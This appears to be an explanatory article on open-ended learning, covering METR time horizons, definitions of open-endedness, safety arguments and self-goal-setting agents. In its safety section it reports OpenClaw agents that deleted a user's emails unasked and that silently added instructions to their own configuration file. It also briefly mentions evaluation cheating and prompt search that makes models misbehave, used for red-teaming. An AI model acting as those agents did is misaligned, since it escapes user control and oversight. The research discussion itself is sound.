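# Open-ended learning: agents that generate their own goals and curricula

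## Agents, tasks and the skills that task tests leave out

Open-ended learning is a field of AI research that tries to build systems that keep producing new challenges and developing new abilities without a person setting each task. With most AI systems, a person picks the problem, decides what counts as solving it, and stops when the system does well enough. Researchers in open-ended learning try to hand some of those decisions to the system, drawing on evolutionary biology, robotics and child psychology as well as machine learning. Their work is now relevant to the language models behind commercial AI agents, which complete long tasks but are mostly tested on tasks someone else has chosen.

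### Basic terms

An agent is anything that takes in observations and responds with actions, and its environment is whatever those actions affect. One example is a simulated two-legged walker on an obstacle course of stumps, gaps and stairs. Many times a second, it receives numbers describing its joint angles, its speed and the shape of the ground ahead. It responds with four numbers, the turning force at each hip and knee. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network with adjustable weights.

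At the start the weights are random and the walker falls over. To improve, it needs a reward, a number that comes back from the environment after each action. A designer might give the walker points for forward progress, take away a little for motor effort and take away a lot for a fall. The sum of rewards over one attempt is the return:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy to raise its expected return. In a simple version, the walker attempts the course many times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the average. It then changes the weights to make actions from better attempts more likely and actions from worse ones less likely.

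The walker learns to walk without being shown how, but a person built the course, wrote the reward and decided that walking was the thing to learn. If a wall is too high for the walker to clear on any attempt, all the returns are about the same, and the algorithm can't learn from comparing them. Flat ground is just as useless once the walker has mastered it. Normally a person notices the problem and builds a better course.

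A language-model agent fits the same scheme. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and by itself it can only write. Engineers make it an agent by adding a harness, which is code that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. The text so far is the observation, the next command is the action, and the computer is the environment. Companies train these models partly by reinforcement learning. This training has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

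### How evaluators test agents

Suppose someone asks a language-model agent to write a controller that gets the walker across a particular course nine times in ten. The agent has a day of computing time, and a script scores the controller by running it a hundred times. This task has a stated goal, fixed limits and a known scoring method. A bounded task suite is a test made of such tasks, and most well-known comparisons between frontier models use such suites.

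METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the most widely shared summary of such results. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure behind it, the 50% time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most tasks METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length t. The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, about a thousand runs in all, and reviewers look for runs that earned their score by cheating. To the results METR fits a logistic curve, which has this form:

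p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives ln t = ln h − (ln 4)/β, where t is the 80% horizon, which is always shorter than h.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not its speed, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. It also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and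 validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so improving an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than improving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The horizons have grown faster than METR's task suite. In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which was wide because the suite had few very long tasks and was close to saturation. By May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,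 updated the measurements on 20 November with a suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task within reach doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 through 2025 it doubled a little less than twice a year, according to Cotra. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so "a work week" is a rough figure, but there is little doubt that the horizons are growing.

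METR acknowledges that its software tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can evaluate, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. The tasks also require no prior knowledge of a project, so METR compares the agent with a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who has spent years on the code. METR found that agents succeeded less often on messier tasks, and substantially less often when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

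### Six parts of self-direction

Task tests also leave out the work of choosing a task, because someone else always chooses it. For example, a researcher in a plant-disease laboratory whose only instruction is to "do something useful this year" has to do at least six things that a person sitting a test does not.

1. Proposing a goal. Nobody has named a problem, so the researcher must think of some: a rapid field test for wheat rust, a map of where the fungus survives the winter, a resistant variety of wheat.
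2. Pitching its difficulty. Breeding a resistant variety takes far longer than a year, and repeating last year's survey would teach nobody anything. The field test looks hard but possible.
3. Judging its worth. A field test could be new and feasible and still be useless, for instance if farmers spray on fixed dates whatever the result. The researcher has to find out whether anyone would act on it.
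4. Checking success. The project comes without a scorer. The researcher must decide what would count as working, say agreement with the laboratory on 95 leaves in 100, and keep to that line when the first results disappoint.
5. Keeping what one has learned. The recipe that worked, and the four that did not, should still be there to use next year.
6. Changing how one learns. By June half the time has gone on large batches that a cheap trial would have ruled out. The researcher starts running small pilots first, which improves later projects as well as this one.

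From here on, self-direction means these six skills together. This is a working list, and other researchers divide self-direction differently. The skills also overlap, since a view about what is worth doing already shapes which goals come to mind. Separating them is useful because a system may have one skill and lack another. A program that invents ten thousand solvable problems an hour can propose goals and set their difficulty, but it may have no way to tell which problems matter.

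In a METR software task, people or programs outside the agent do nearly all of this. METR chooses the goal, its difficulty and the reason to pursue it, and a program checks the answer. The six attempts are independent, so nothing carries over from one to the next. METR's staff also choose the harness and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks before the test begins.

An agent has more to decide in a long task. METR's example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. An agent that completes a week's worth of such work must set itself subgoals, check intermediate results and keep track of what it has tried. A long time horizon is therefore evidence of some small-scale self-direction toward a goal the agent was given, but much weaker evidence that it would have chosen a goal worth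 a week of work.

A few recent tests come closer to that question. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. On a separate task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models have improved at evaluation design, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, but evidently even a design above the bar was not yet one METR wanted to use. With so few tasks of this kind, it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

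Tests on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original suite. Missing self-direction is not the only possible explanation for this gap. An employee's request relies on context that the model may lack and often doesn't state what counts as success, and either problem could cause an agent to fail even if it could choose its own goals. These are also still assigned tasks. Even the evaluation-design test, which depends heavily on judging worth, began with METR telling the model what to make.

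### Where the research came from

The idea of leaving out the assigned goal is much older than language models. One source is artificial life, the attempt to reproduce the processes of living things in software. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processor time. Ray gave them no score to maximise. Programs that copied themselves well left more copies. The single ancestor was 80 instructions long. Its descendants included parasites about half that length, which used their neighbours' copying code, and later hosts that could resist them. After a while, surprising new programs appeared less often. Explaining this slowdown, in Tierra and in its successors, became a standing problem for the field.

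Researchers in developmental robotics wanted robots that learn as small children seem to, and they borrowed from psychology the idea of intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake rather than for an outside reward. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improvement in its own predictions. Under this scheme, the agent gets no lasting reward from anything it already predicts well, or from pure noise, which it can never learn to predict. In the 2000s Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and their colleagues tried a related scheme on a robot dog lying on a baby's play mat. The dog went from undirected movement to biting and swatting the toys within reach, though no one had rewarded it for touching them.

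Evolutionary algorithms usually work towards a fixed goal. They copy the best candidates in a population with random changes, score the copies against the goal, and repeat. In 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search, which selects candidates for novelty instead. In their maze experiments, it favoured simulated robots that finished where no earlier robot had, regardless of how close they were to the exit. In mazes with misleading dead ends, it found the exit more reliably than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit. Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, partly inspired the method.

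Researchers combined these lines of work with reinforcement learning in the late 2010s, when programs began to generate obstacle courses together with the walkers that learned on them. In 2019 Jeff Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms, systems that would produce general AI largely by inventing their own training. Researchers then began using language models in this work, both as components and as subjects. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), covers work from before and after this change. The early chapters cover tools for building game levels and adversarial training for game-playing agents. The last experiment is an evolutionary search for varied prompts that make a language model misbehave, a method that has since helped to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

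Together, these researchers have worked on every item in the researcher's year, usually one or two at a time and often in environments as small as a maze or a play mat. Frontier agents can now do a week of assigned work. Has this research produced the skills they would need to assign the work themselves, or does it show how hard those skills are to build?

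## What makes a system open-ended

Tierra produced parasites and then hosts that resisted them, but over time it produced fewer and fewer surprises. Whether such a system has stopped being open-ended depends on who is observing it and what would surprise them, and researchers often left both vague. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) includes the observer in its definition of open-endedness. Several later papers use this definition or try to improve on it.

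### Novelty and learnability

In this definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, which are things someone can inspect, such as policies, images, environments or proofs. An observer, which may be a person or a program, looks at the artifacts in order and keeps a predictive model of them. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer uses the model to predict a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong that prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over any randomness in the system.

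The system is novel to the observer if:

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research laboratory as the system, its papers as the artifacts, and a student at another laboratory as the observer. If the student stopped learning at any point, then for every paper produced after that, there would be a still later one that the student would find harder to predict. To someone who knows only Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's equations are hard to predict, quantum mechanics is harder, and present-day particle physics is harder still.

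The system is learnable if:

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means reading more of the earlier papers always helps the student predict a given later paper. A system is open-ended to an observer when both conditions hold. The observer keeps being surprised, but "in a way that makes sense in retrospect", a phrase Hughes and colleagues take from the artificial-life researcher Lisa Soros.

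The table applies the two conditions to three systems, with invented numbers.

| System | Loss ℓ(t, T) | 10 seen, predicting no. 20 | 10 seen, predicting no. 40 | 15 seen, predicting no. 20 | Novel | Learnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended system | T − t | 10 | 30 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Noisy screen | 2 + 1/t | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.07 | no | yes |
| Screen switched to unrelated channels | depends on the channel | 8 | 9 | 8 | possibly | no |

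The noisy screen shows random specks. Its loss has the form c + 1/t, where c is the part due to pure chance. With time the observer learns how the specks are distributed, so 1/t shrinks, but all later frames are equally hard to predict. On the switched screen, a new channel may well be a surprise, but the observer can't predict it from earlier channels, so watching for longer doesn't help.

A much duller system also has the loss T − t. In this system, a marker moves one step left or right at each tick, depending on a coin flip. The best guess of its future position is its present one, and the average squared error of that guess is exactly T − t, so the marker is open-ended to an observer who scores predictions by squared error. Watching for longer teaches this observer nothing about the coin. It only gives the observer a more recent position to predict from, which the learnability condition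 doesn't distinguish from real learning.

Hughes and colleagues would answer that interestingness lies in the choice of loss, so an observer who doesn't care where the marker is should use a loss that ignores it. They require the observer to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system, because otherwise an observer could throw the artifacts away, invent better ones and credit the system with them. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that somebody has to decide what is worth predicting before applying the definition, and the definition provides no way to make that judgment.

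A system can also satisfy both conditions with almost no novelty. If the marker's steps keep shrinking, so that the loss is 2⁻ᵗ − 2⁻ᵀ, then later positions are always a little harder to predict and a longer history always helps. Yet after ten steps, the loss on any future position stays below a thousandth.

The learnability condition is strict: it fails if the observer learns nothing from even one artifact. Hughes and colleagues offer a looser version in which a longer history only has to be unlikely to make predictions worse. They also restate the definition in terms of compression, replacing the loss with the number of bits the observer needs to describe an artifact. An open-ended system then produces artifacts that take more and more bits to describe, but the observer needs fewer bits to describe any given artifact after seeing a longer history.

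### One system, several observers

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as open-ended. The artifacts are the successive policies it produced in training, which won with moves that professionals would rarely have played. Professionals who studied the moves improved, and further training still produced policies that beat them. AlphaGo would not count as open-ended for every observer. An oracle that already knew perfect play, and tracked only how often each policy beat it, would find nothing new. An average club player would be surprised earlier than a professional, but would at some point stop learning because the moves had become too strange to imitate.

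An open-ended system can also have large gaps in its abilities. Researchers later found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. AlphaGo also had very little self-direction, since people chose the game and its rules determined the winner. Of the six skills, self-play mainly supplied the right difficulty, because the opponent was always about as strong as the learner. A system can therefore be open-ended by this definition and still depend on people for most of the six skills.

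A second case is a person reading Wikipedia in a well-chosen order. New articles keep surprising the reader, and earlier ones help with later ones because the subjects are connected. Eventually the reader's memory fills up and learnability fails, because someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the article on the chain rule, however much they have read. A reader with a better memory could continue with the same encyclopedia. On a narrow subject such as elliptic-curve cryptography, novelty would fail first because the reader would run out of articles.

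Hughes and colleagues set a limit τ on how long the observer watches. A system is finitely open-ended if the conditions hold up to τ, and infinitely open-ended if they hold for any τ. Their example of a finitely open-ended system is AdA, a DeepMind agent that trains on a vast range of simulated tasks. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. On the evidence so far, every artificial system anyone has run is at best finitely open-ended, so the useful questions are how long a system stays open-ended and what stops it.

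### Rival definitions

An older approach is to look at how a system is built. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions that any evolving system would have to meet:

1. Individuals must pass a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and it must not be trivial. On Earth they must grow and maintain a working reproductive system.
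2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the way the system represents individuals may cap their size or complexity.

The four conditions do not include ranking individuals by fitness, because nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to others, and a ranking may eliminate the ones that would. The conditions were tested in Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. Each creature gets one attempt to plant itself somewhere that matches its own colours, and it may reproduce only if it succeeds. At first only the colourful borders of the world are suitable, but every planted creature adds its colours to the world and so creates places where others can plant themselves. When the experimenters removed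 one of the four conditions, evolution in Chromaria stagnated.

A designer can check these conditions before running the system, which is impossible with a definition based on output. But the conditions are hypotheses, since the Chromaria experiment tested only one of them, in a single small world, and Soros and Stanley leave open whether meeting all four is enough for open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues describe learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion, but the resemblance is loose because the criterion applies to the creatures in a system and learnability to an observer watching them.

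Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, sought a single elementary property instead of a list. They call a process open-ended to an observer if, at any time, something the observer considers new is still to come. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct things. They admit that trivial processes qualify, such as an agent setting itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3, or of moving at speeds ever closer to its maximum. One remedy is a more demanding observer. Another is to require a stream of new kinds of goal as well as new goals of each kind, although they concede that the kinds could be trivial too. The definition by Hughes and colleagues excludes counting, because an observer who has spotted the rule predicts every later number perfectly, but it doesn't exclude the coin-flipping marker.

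Two other definitions would probably exclude the marker. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, a review of attempts to create life in software, describes one by Banzhaf and colleagues that classifies novelty by its effect on a scientist's model of the system. Variation is something new that the model already allows for. Innovation requires changing the model, and transformation requires changing the concepts behind it. An open-ended system must keep producing innovations and transformations, but the marker only produces variation. This standard is extremely hard to meet because each innovation opens a new space that soon offers only variation.

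*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) connects novelty to usefulness. It defines an environment as open-ended if an agent can keep improving in it only by acquiring information at a rate that doesn't fall to zero. Neither unlimited rewards nor an infinite choice of actions is enough. With the shrinking marker, the useful information dwindles. Following the ordinary marker takes a steady supply of information but doesn't make the agent better at anything. However, the definition needs a measure of performance, and it's unclear who would provide one in a system without an assigned goal.

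The artificial-life researchers Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham doubt that quantifying open-endedness is the right aim, because any measure rests on a model of how the system behaves, and an open-ended system will eventually do something outside the model. Hughes and colleagues disagree, arguing that once the observer is fixed, one can prove theorems about open-endedness and test it by experiment. Their observer updates its model as artifacts arrive, which meets part of the objection, but its loss function stays fixed. For example, a loss that scores predictions of obstacle heights on a course won't register it if the walkers start signalling to one another.

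### Attempts to measure it

Even with an agreed definition, no experiment can confirm that a system is open-ended because, as Sigaud and colleagues point out, one would have to wait forever. The 2024 definition has two conditions, novelty and learnability. Evidence that a longer history made one prediction worse would refute learnability, but no finite record can refute novelty, because an artifact that is harder to predict may still appear. Both conditions concern averages, so an experimenter would ideally run several copies of the system.

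Hughes and colleagues suggest three practical substitutes: asking people how new and how learnable they find the artifacts, having a language model judge them, or training a predictor on the sequence and recording its errors. *ROTATE* (2025), which trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, sets out the definition's formulas in an appendix and argues that its method satisfies them. *TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to an experiment with a separate observer. Language-model agents share a world and build on objects that others have left there, while another model, the "AI Anthropologist", studies them without intervening. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) aims to measure how agents investigate, using the records they leave of their work.

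A high novelty score may be weak evidence of ability. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, in *General intelligence requires rethinking exploration* (2023), imagine a process that trains an agent on an endless series of mazes while expanding the agent's memory. Every maze is new, and the agent may struggle with each before solving it, so the process scores well on both novelty and the number of newly solved tasks, even though the agent learns only to solve mazes. They found no accepted measure of open-ended learning that tracks growth in general capability. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* still describes the field as lacking a rigorous definition, let alone a standard test.

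### Does superhuman intelligence require open-endedness?

The title of the 2024 paper makes a strong claim, and the argument for it has four premises.

1. A superhuman intelligence can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People acquire new knowledge and technology by open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses them across the board must be capable of it too.
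3. Training on a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to produce this ability. Invention means responding to what one has already made, and people seldom keep full records of how they came to a discovery.
4. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents, already contain much human knowledge and some sense of what people find interesting. Earlier open-ended systems lacked both.

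Hughes and colleagues conclude that superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They expect that the fastest route to it will combine foundation models with algorithms that keep proposing ideas, testing them and learning from the results, as scientists do.

If the tasks in the first premise include invention, the conclusion follows almost immediately, but mostly because the definition of superhuman intelligence already contained it. If they don't, a system might outdo people on a very long list of tasks without ever adding a new one. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues note that an algorithm whose objective is to build an AI that passes the Turing test need not produce anything new once it has succeeded. A system capable of invention also need not invent endlessly. It could be superhuman but make discoveries only on request, and be idle most of the time.

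The choice of observer causes a further difficulty. Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority, but a superhuman system might produce work that no human could learn from. By their definition, that system would not be open-ended to people, but it would still be superhuman. The argument therefore supports only the claim that a superhuman intelligence must be open-ended to human observers if it keeps making discoveries people can understand and use, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

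Alongside the third premise, Hughes and colleagues judged that the foundation models of 2024 were not open-ended. They compared a foundation model to the noisy screen because the model had learned a fixed dataset, and an observer who had learned the same dataset would eventually find nothing new in its output. They accepted that these models might seem open-ended to people on broad subjects, because no person can learn such a dataset. For narrower subjects, they pointed to the models' failures at planning. They also noted exceptions to this argument when companies retrain models on new data and when a model responds to new material in its context.

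Since then the exceptions have become normal practice. Companies train models by reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts at coding and mathematics, and a harness gives an agent results that were in no dataset. The comparison with the noisy screen no longer fits, but that doesn't make today's models open-ended, because an agent can learn from its own attempts at a limited set of problems and then run out, as AdA did.

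### Novelty and safety

If a system is novel, an observer relying on what they know today will find some later artifact harder to predict than any given earlier one. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) base a safety argument on this property in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. Suppose a system makes scientific discoveries and inspectors approve it after examining the first hundred. Their approval covers only discoveries like those, but the definition guarantees that less predictable ones will follow, and one might be a method for making a dangerous pathogen. Inspectors therefore have to test the system for safety before release and for as long as it runs.

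Unpredictable systems can be harmless, as the coin-flipping marker is. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply loss of alignment, which also depends on human values. The formulas show only that an early inspection can't rule out harm.

Learnability provides a partial reply. Novelty concerns an observer whose knowledge stops at time t, but real observers can keep watching. If the loss is T − t, an observer who has seen ten artifacts has a loss of 990 on artifact 1,000, but one who has seen 999 has a loss of only 1. In that system, the next artifact is always equally hard to predict. Learnability doesn't guarantee this in general. The loss T² − t² also satisfies both novelty and learnability, but the loss on the next artifact rises from 21 after ten artifacts to 2,001 after a thousand, so even an observer who has seen every artifact so far predicts each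 new one less accurately. Learning from an artifact afterwards also doesn't prevent any harm it causes immediately.

Hughes and colleagues have another reply, based on human observers. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, its output has stopped being learnable, so the system is no longer open-ended to them. Keeping the output understandable to people is therefore part of building an open-ended system, and Hughes and colleagues urge researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together. This is a sensible design goal but offers little reassurance, because a system that people can no longer understand keeps running even though it no longer counts as open-ended.

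An open-ended system is harder to steer than to follow. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish the designer's goals, the search process's reward, and the goals the resulting agents develop. In ordinary machine learning, the reward is usually a direct translation of the designer's goal. In open-ended search, it is often a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good. Biological evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction but produced humans, who use birth control to avoid reproducing. Ecoffet and colleagues don't see this gap as simply a failure because, they argue, most of what people value, such as justice and art, depends on humans having moved beyond evolution's incentive. Keeping agents strictly to the search's reward might therefore prevent the best outcomes as well as the worst.

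Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether anyone can control an open-ended process. People bred wolves into dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to killer bees, and the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for. People succeeded when they selected among the products of evolution over many generations, and failed when they released something into a living system that nobody fully understood. This gives some reason to expect that shaping an agent produced by open-ended search will be easier than steering the search itself. Four cases from biology can't settle the question, and Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations. One experiment they propose is to run a search for a while, split it into copies with different random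 seeds, and see how far the copies diverge.

Sheth and colleagues add recent incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts on its user's behalf. One agent began deleting a user's emails after its software ran short of working memory and discarded an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The email case has little to do with novelty, since the agent was pursuing an assigned task and had lost a rule. The configuration case is closer to the concern, because the agent altered the instructions meant to guide it. Sheth and colleagues also argue that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their main illustration is OpenClaw's registry of add-on skills, which grew past 5,400 skills within 60 days and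 in which an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Although the registry grew faster than it was secured, one case doesn't establish that this trade-off is unavoidable.

One of their proposed safeguards, a limit on how much each artifact may differ from the one before, addresses the gap that learnability leaves. An observer who guessed that the next artifact would be much like the last could then never be far wrong, even if artifacts much further ahead remained unpredictable. But a limit tight enough for people to keep up would slow the system to roughly the pace at which people learn.

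## Goals an agent sets for itself

AlphaGo counts as open-ended by the 2024 definition, although its only goal, winning at Go, came from its designers. Proposing goals, the first skill in the plant researcher's year, is a separate problem that researchers in developmental robotics have worked on for decades. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) connects their work to reinforcement learning and provides a common vocabulary.

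### What counts as a goal

In that vocabulary, a goal is a pair:

g = (z, R)

Here z is a compact description of the goal, and R is a function that scores how far the agent has achieved it. For a robot arm at a table, z might be target coordinates for a red block, and R might return 1 when the block is within a centimetre of them and 0 otherwise. If the goal is a sentence such as "put the cylinder in the drawer", z is a list of numbers encoding the sentence, and R is a classifier that checks whether the state of the table matches the sentence. The agent needs R as well as z, because an agent that can generate the words "tidy the table" but can't tell a tidy table from an untidy one has no score to learn from.

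An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") generates its own goals and learns to reach them. Its policy takes a description of the goal, z, as an extra input, so one neural network can pursue many goals. Such an agent might also learn how to describe goals, which goals exist, which to practise now and how to score them. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if people supplied everything else. This definition is broad, and whether a system meets it can depend on what one counts as part of the agent. Before each episode, the game-playing program Agent57 picks a number that sets the balance between the game's rewards and rewards for exploring. Its designers didn't describe this as choosing a goal, but one can call Agent57 autotelic if one treats the number as a goal and the procedure that picks it as part of the agent.

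An agent that is said to set its own goals may have any of three abilities. The first is curiosity about outcomes without a goal, as when a robot arm knocks blocks off a table because it can't predict where they will land. The second is choosing from a goal space, the set of goals the designers made available, as when the arm picks a target position for a block. The third is inventing a new kind of goal. If the goal space contains only positions and the arm comes up with "sort the blocks by colour", it also needs a new way to check success. Most results so far concern the second ability.

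One round of practice for an arm that chooses its own goals goes like this:

1. The arm observes the table and samples a goal, say the red block at the left edge.
2. The policy acts for a fixed number of steps, and the block ends up in the middle of the table.
3. The algorithm stores the attempt and gives a copy of it a different goal, one that the attempt happened to reach. As an attempt at the left edge it scores 0, but as an attempt at the middle it scores 1. This trick, called hindsight relabelling, lets the arm learn from failures.
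4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy on both versions.
5. The algorithm updates the rule for sampling goals. A more advanced agent also updates its descriptions and its scoring function.

The sampling rule needs some measure of which goals are worth practising, and this is where intrinsic motivation comes in.

### Curiosity and learning progress

Many early curious robots sought out prediction errors. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) reviews designs in which one module predicts the result of each action and another predicts the first module's error. The robot takes the action with the largest expected error. This works if the robot can learn to predict everything around it, because errors shrink with practice and the robot moves on. But a robot that runs fast into a wall might bounce in a way it can't predict. The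 bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall. The error never falls, so the robot keeps hitting the wall. A noisy screen would hold its attention in the same way, and the field calls this the noisy TV problem (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026, *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*).

Schmidhuber's scheme avoids this by rewarding the fall in error instead of the error itself. If the error on the bounce was 0.8 last week and is 0.8 today, the reward is zero. If the error on a rolling ball has dropped from 0.6 to 0.4, the reward is 0.2.

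A robot rewarded for reducing its error can still get rewards without learning anything, just by switching activities. Suppose its error is 0.7 when it grips objects and 0.1 when it follows a light. If the reward is the drop from its previous error to its latest one, switching from gripping to following the light gives it a reward of 0.6. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore compared errors only between similar situations. The robot dog on the play mat used this method and moved on from easy activities to harder ones.

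The same idea applies to goals, with success rates in place of errors. Learning progress on a goal is the improvement the agent would make by practising it. Nobody can measure that in advance, so most systems use recent improvement as a substitute:

progress(g) = current success rate on g − earlier success rate on g

The table shows this for an imaginary robot arm.

| Goal | Earlier success | Current success | Learning progress |
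|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a block to a target | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Touch a block | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Drop a coin so that it lands heads up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stack six blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a block, after a week without practice | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

An arm that samples goals in proportion to progress will practise sliding and ignore the coin. The learnability score p(1−p), covered in the next section, is instead highest for goals like the coin. Many systems use the absolute value of progress, with which the arm would also go back to flipping blocks, a skill it is losing.

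An agent that chooses goals by recent progress can't tell a hard goal, such as stacking six blocks, from an impossible one until it first succeeds, so practical systems also pick some goals at random. Recent progress can also make a goal look more promising than it is. If the success rate on a goal has just risen from 0.2 to 0.95, the agent has almost no room left to improve on it.

### Goals set by an opponent

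Another approach is to train one agent to set goals for another. In Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, two policies called Alice and Bob take turns controlling the same body. Alice acts for a while and stops. Bob then has to undo what Alice did or, if the environment can be reset, reach the same final state. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, the rewards are:

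Bob: −c·t_B

Alice: c·max(0, t_B − t_A)

The constant c only sets the scale. If Bob fails, t_B is the time left in the episode. With c = 1 and a limit of 30 steps, Alice earns 25 − 5 = 20 for a 5-step task that Bob fails, but only 18 − 12 = 6 for a 12-step task that he fails. She earns nothing for a task that Bob completes as fast as she did. Alice therefore does best with the shortest tasks that Bob can't yet do, which are usually just beyond his ability.

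Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a small, fully predictable environment, this game ends with Bob knowing the quickest route between any two states. Suppose neither player can improve while the other stays the same. Alice can't be earning any reward, because Bob would then be slower than Alice on some task and could improve. Bob also can't be slow on a task that Alice never sets, because Alice could earn a reward by setting it. Neural networks in a large environment may never reach this balance, but the early behaviour is encouraging. In a corridor with 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held Bob back, because it never set long journeys. A trained Alice set longer ones as Bob improved.

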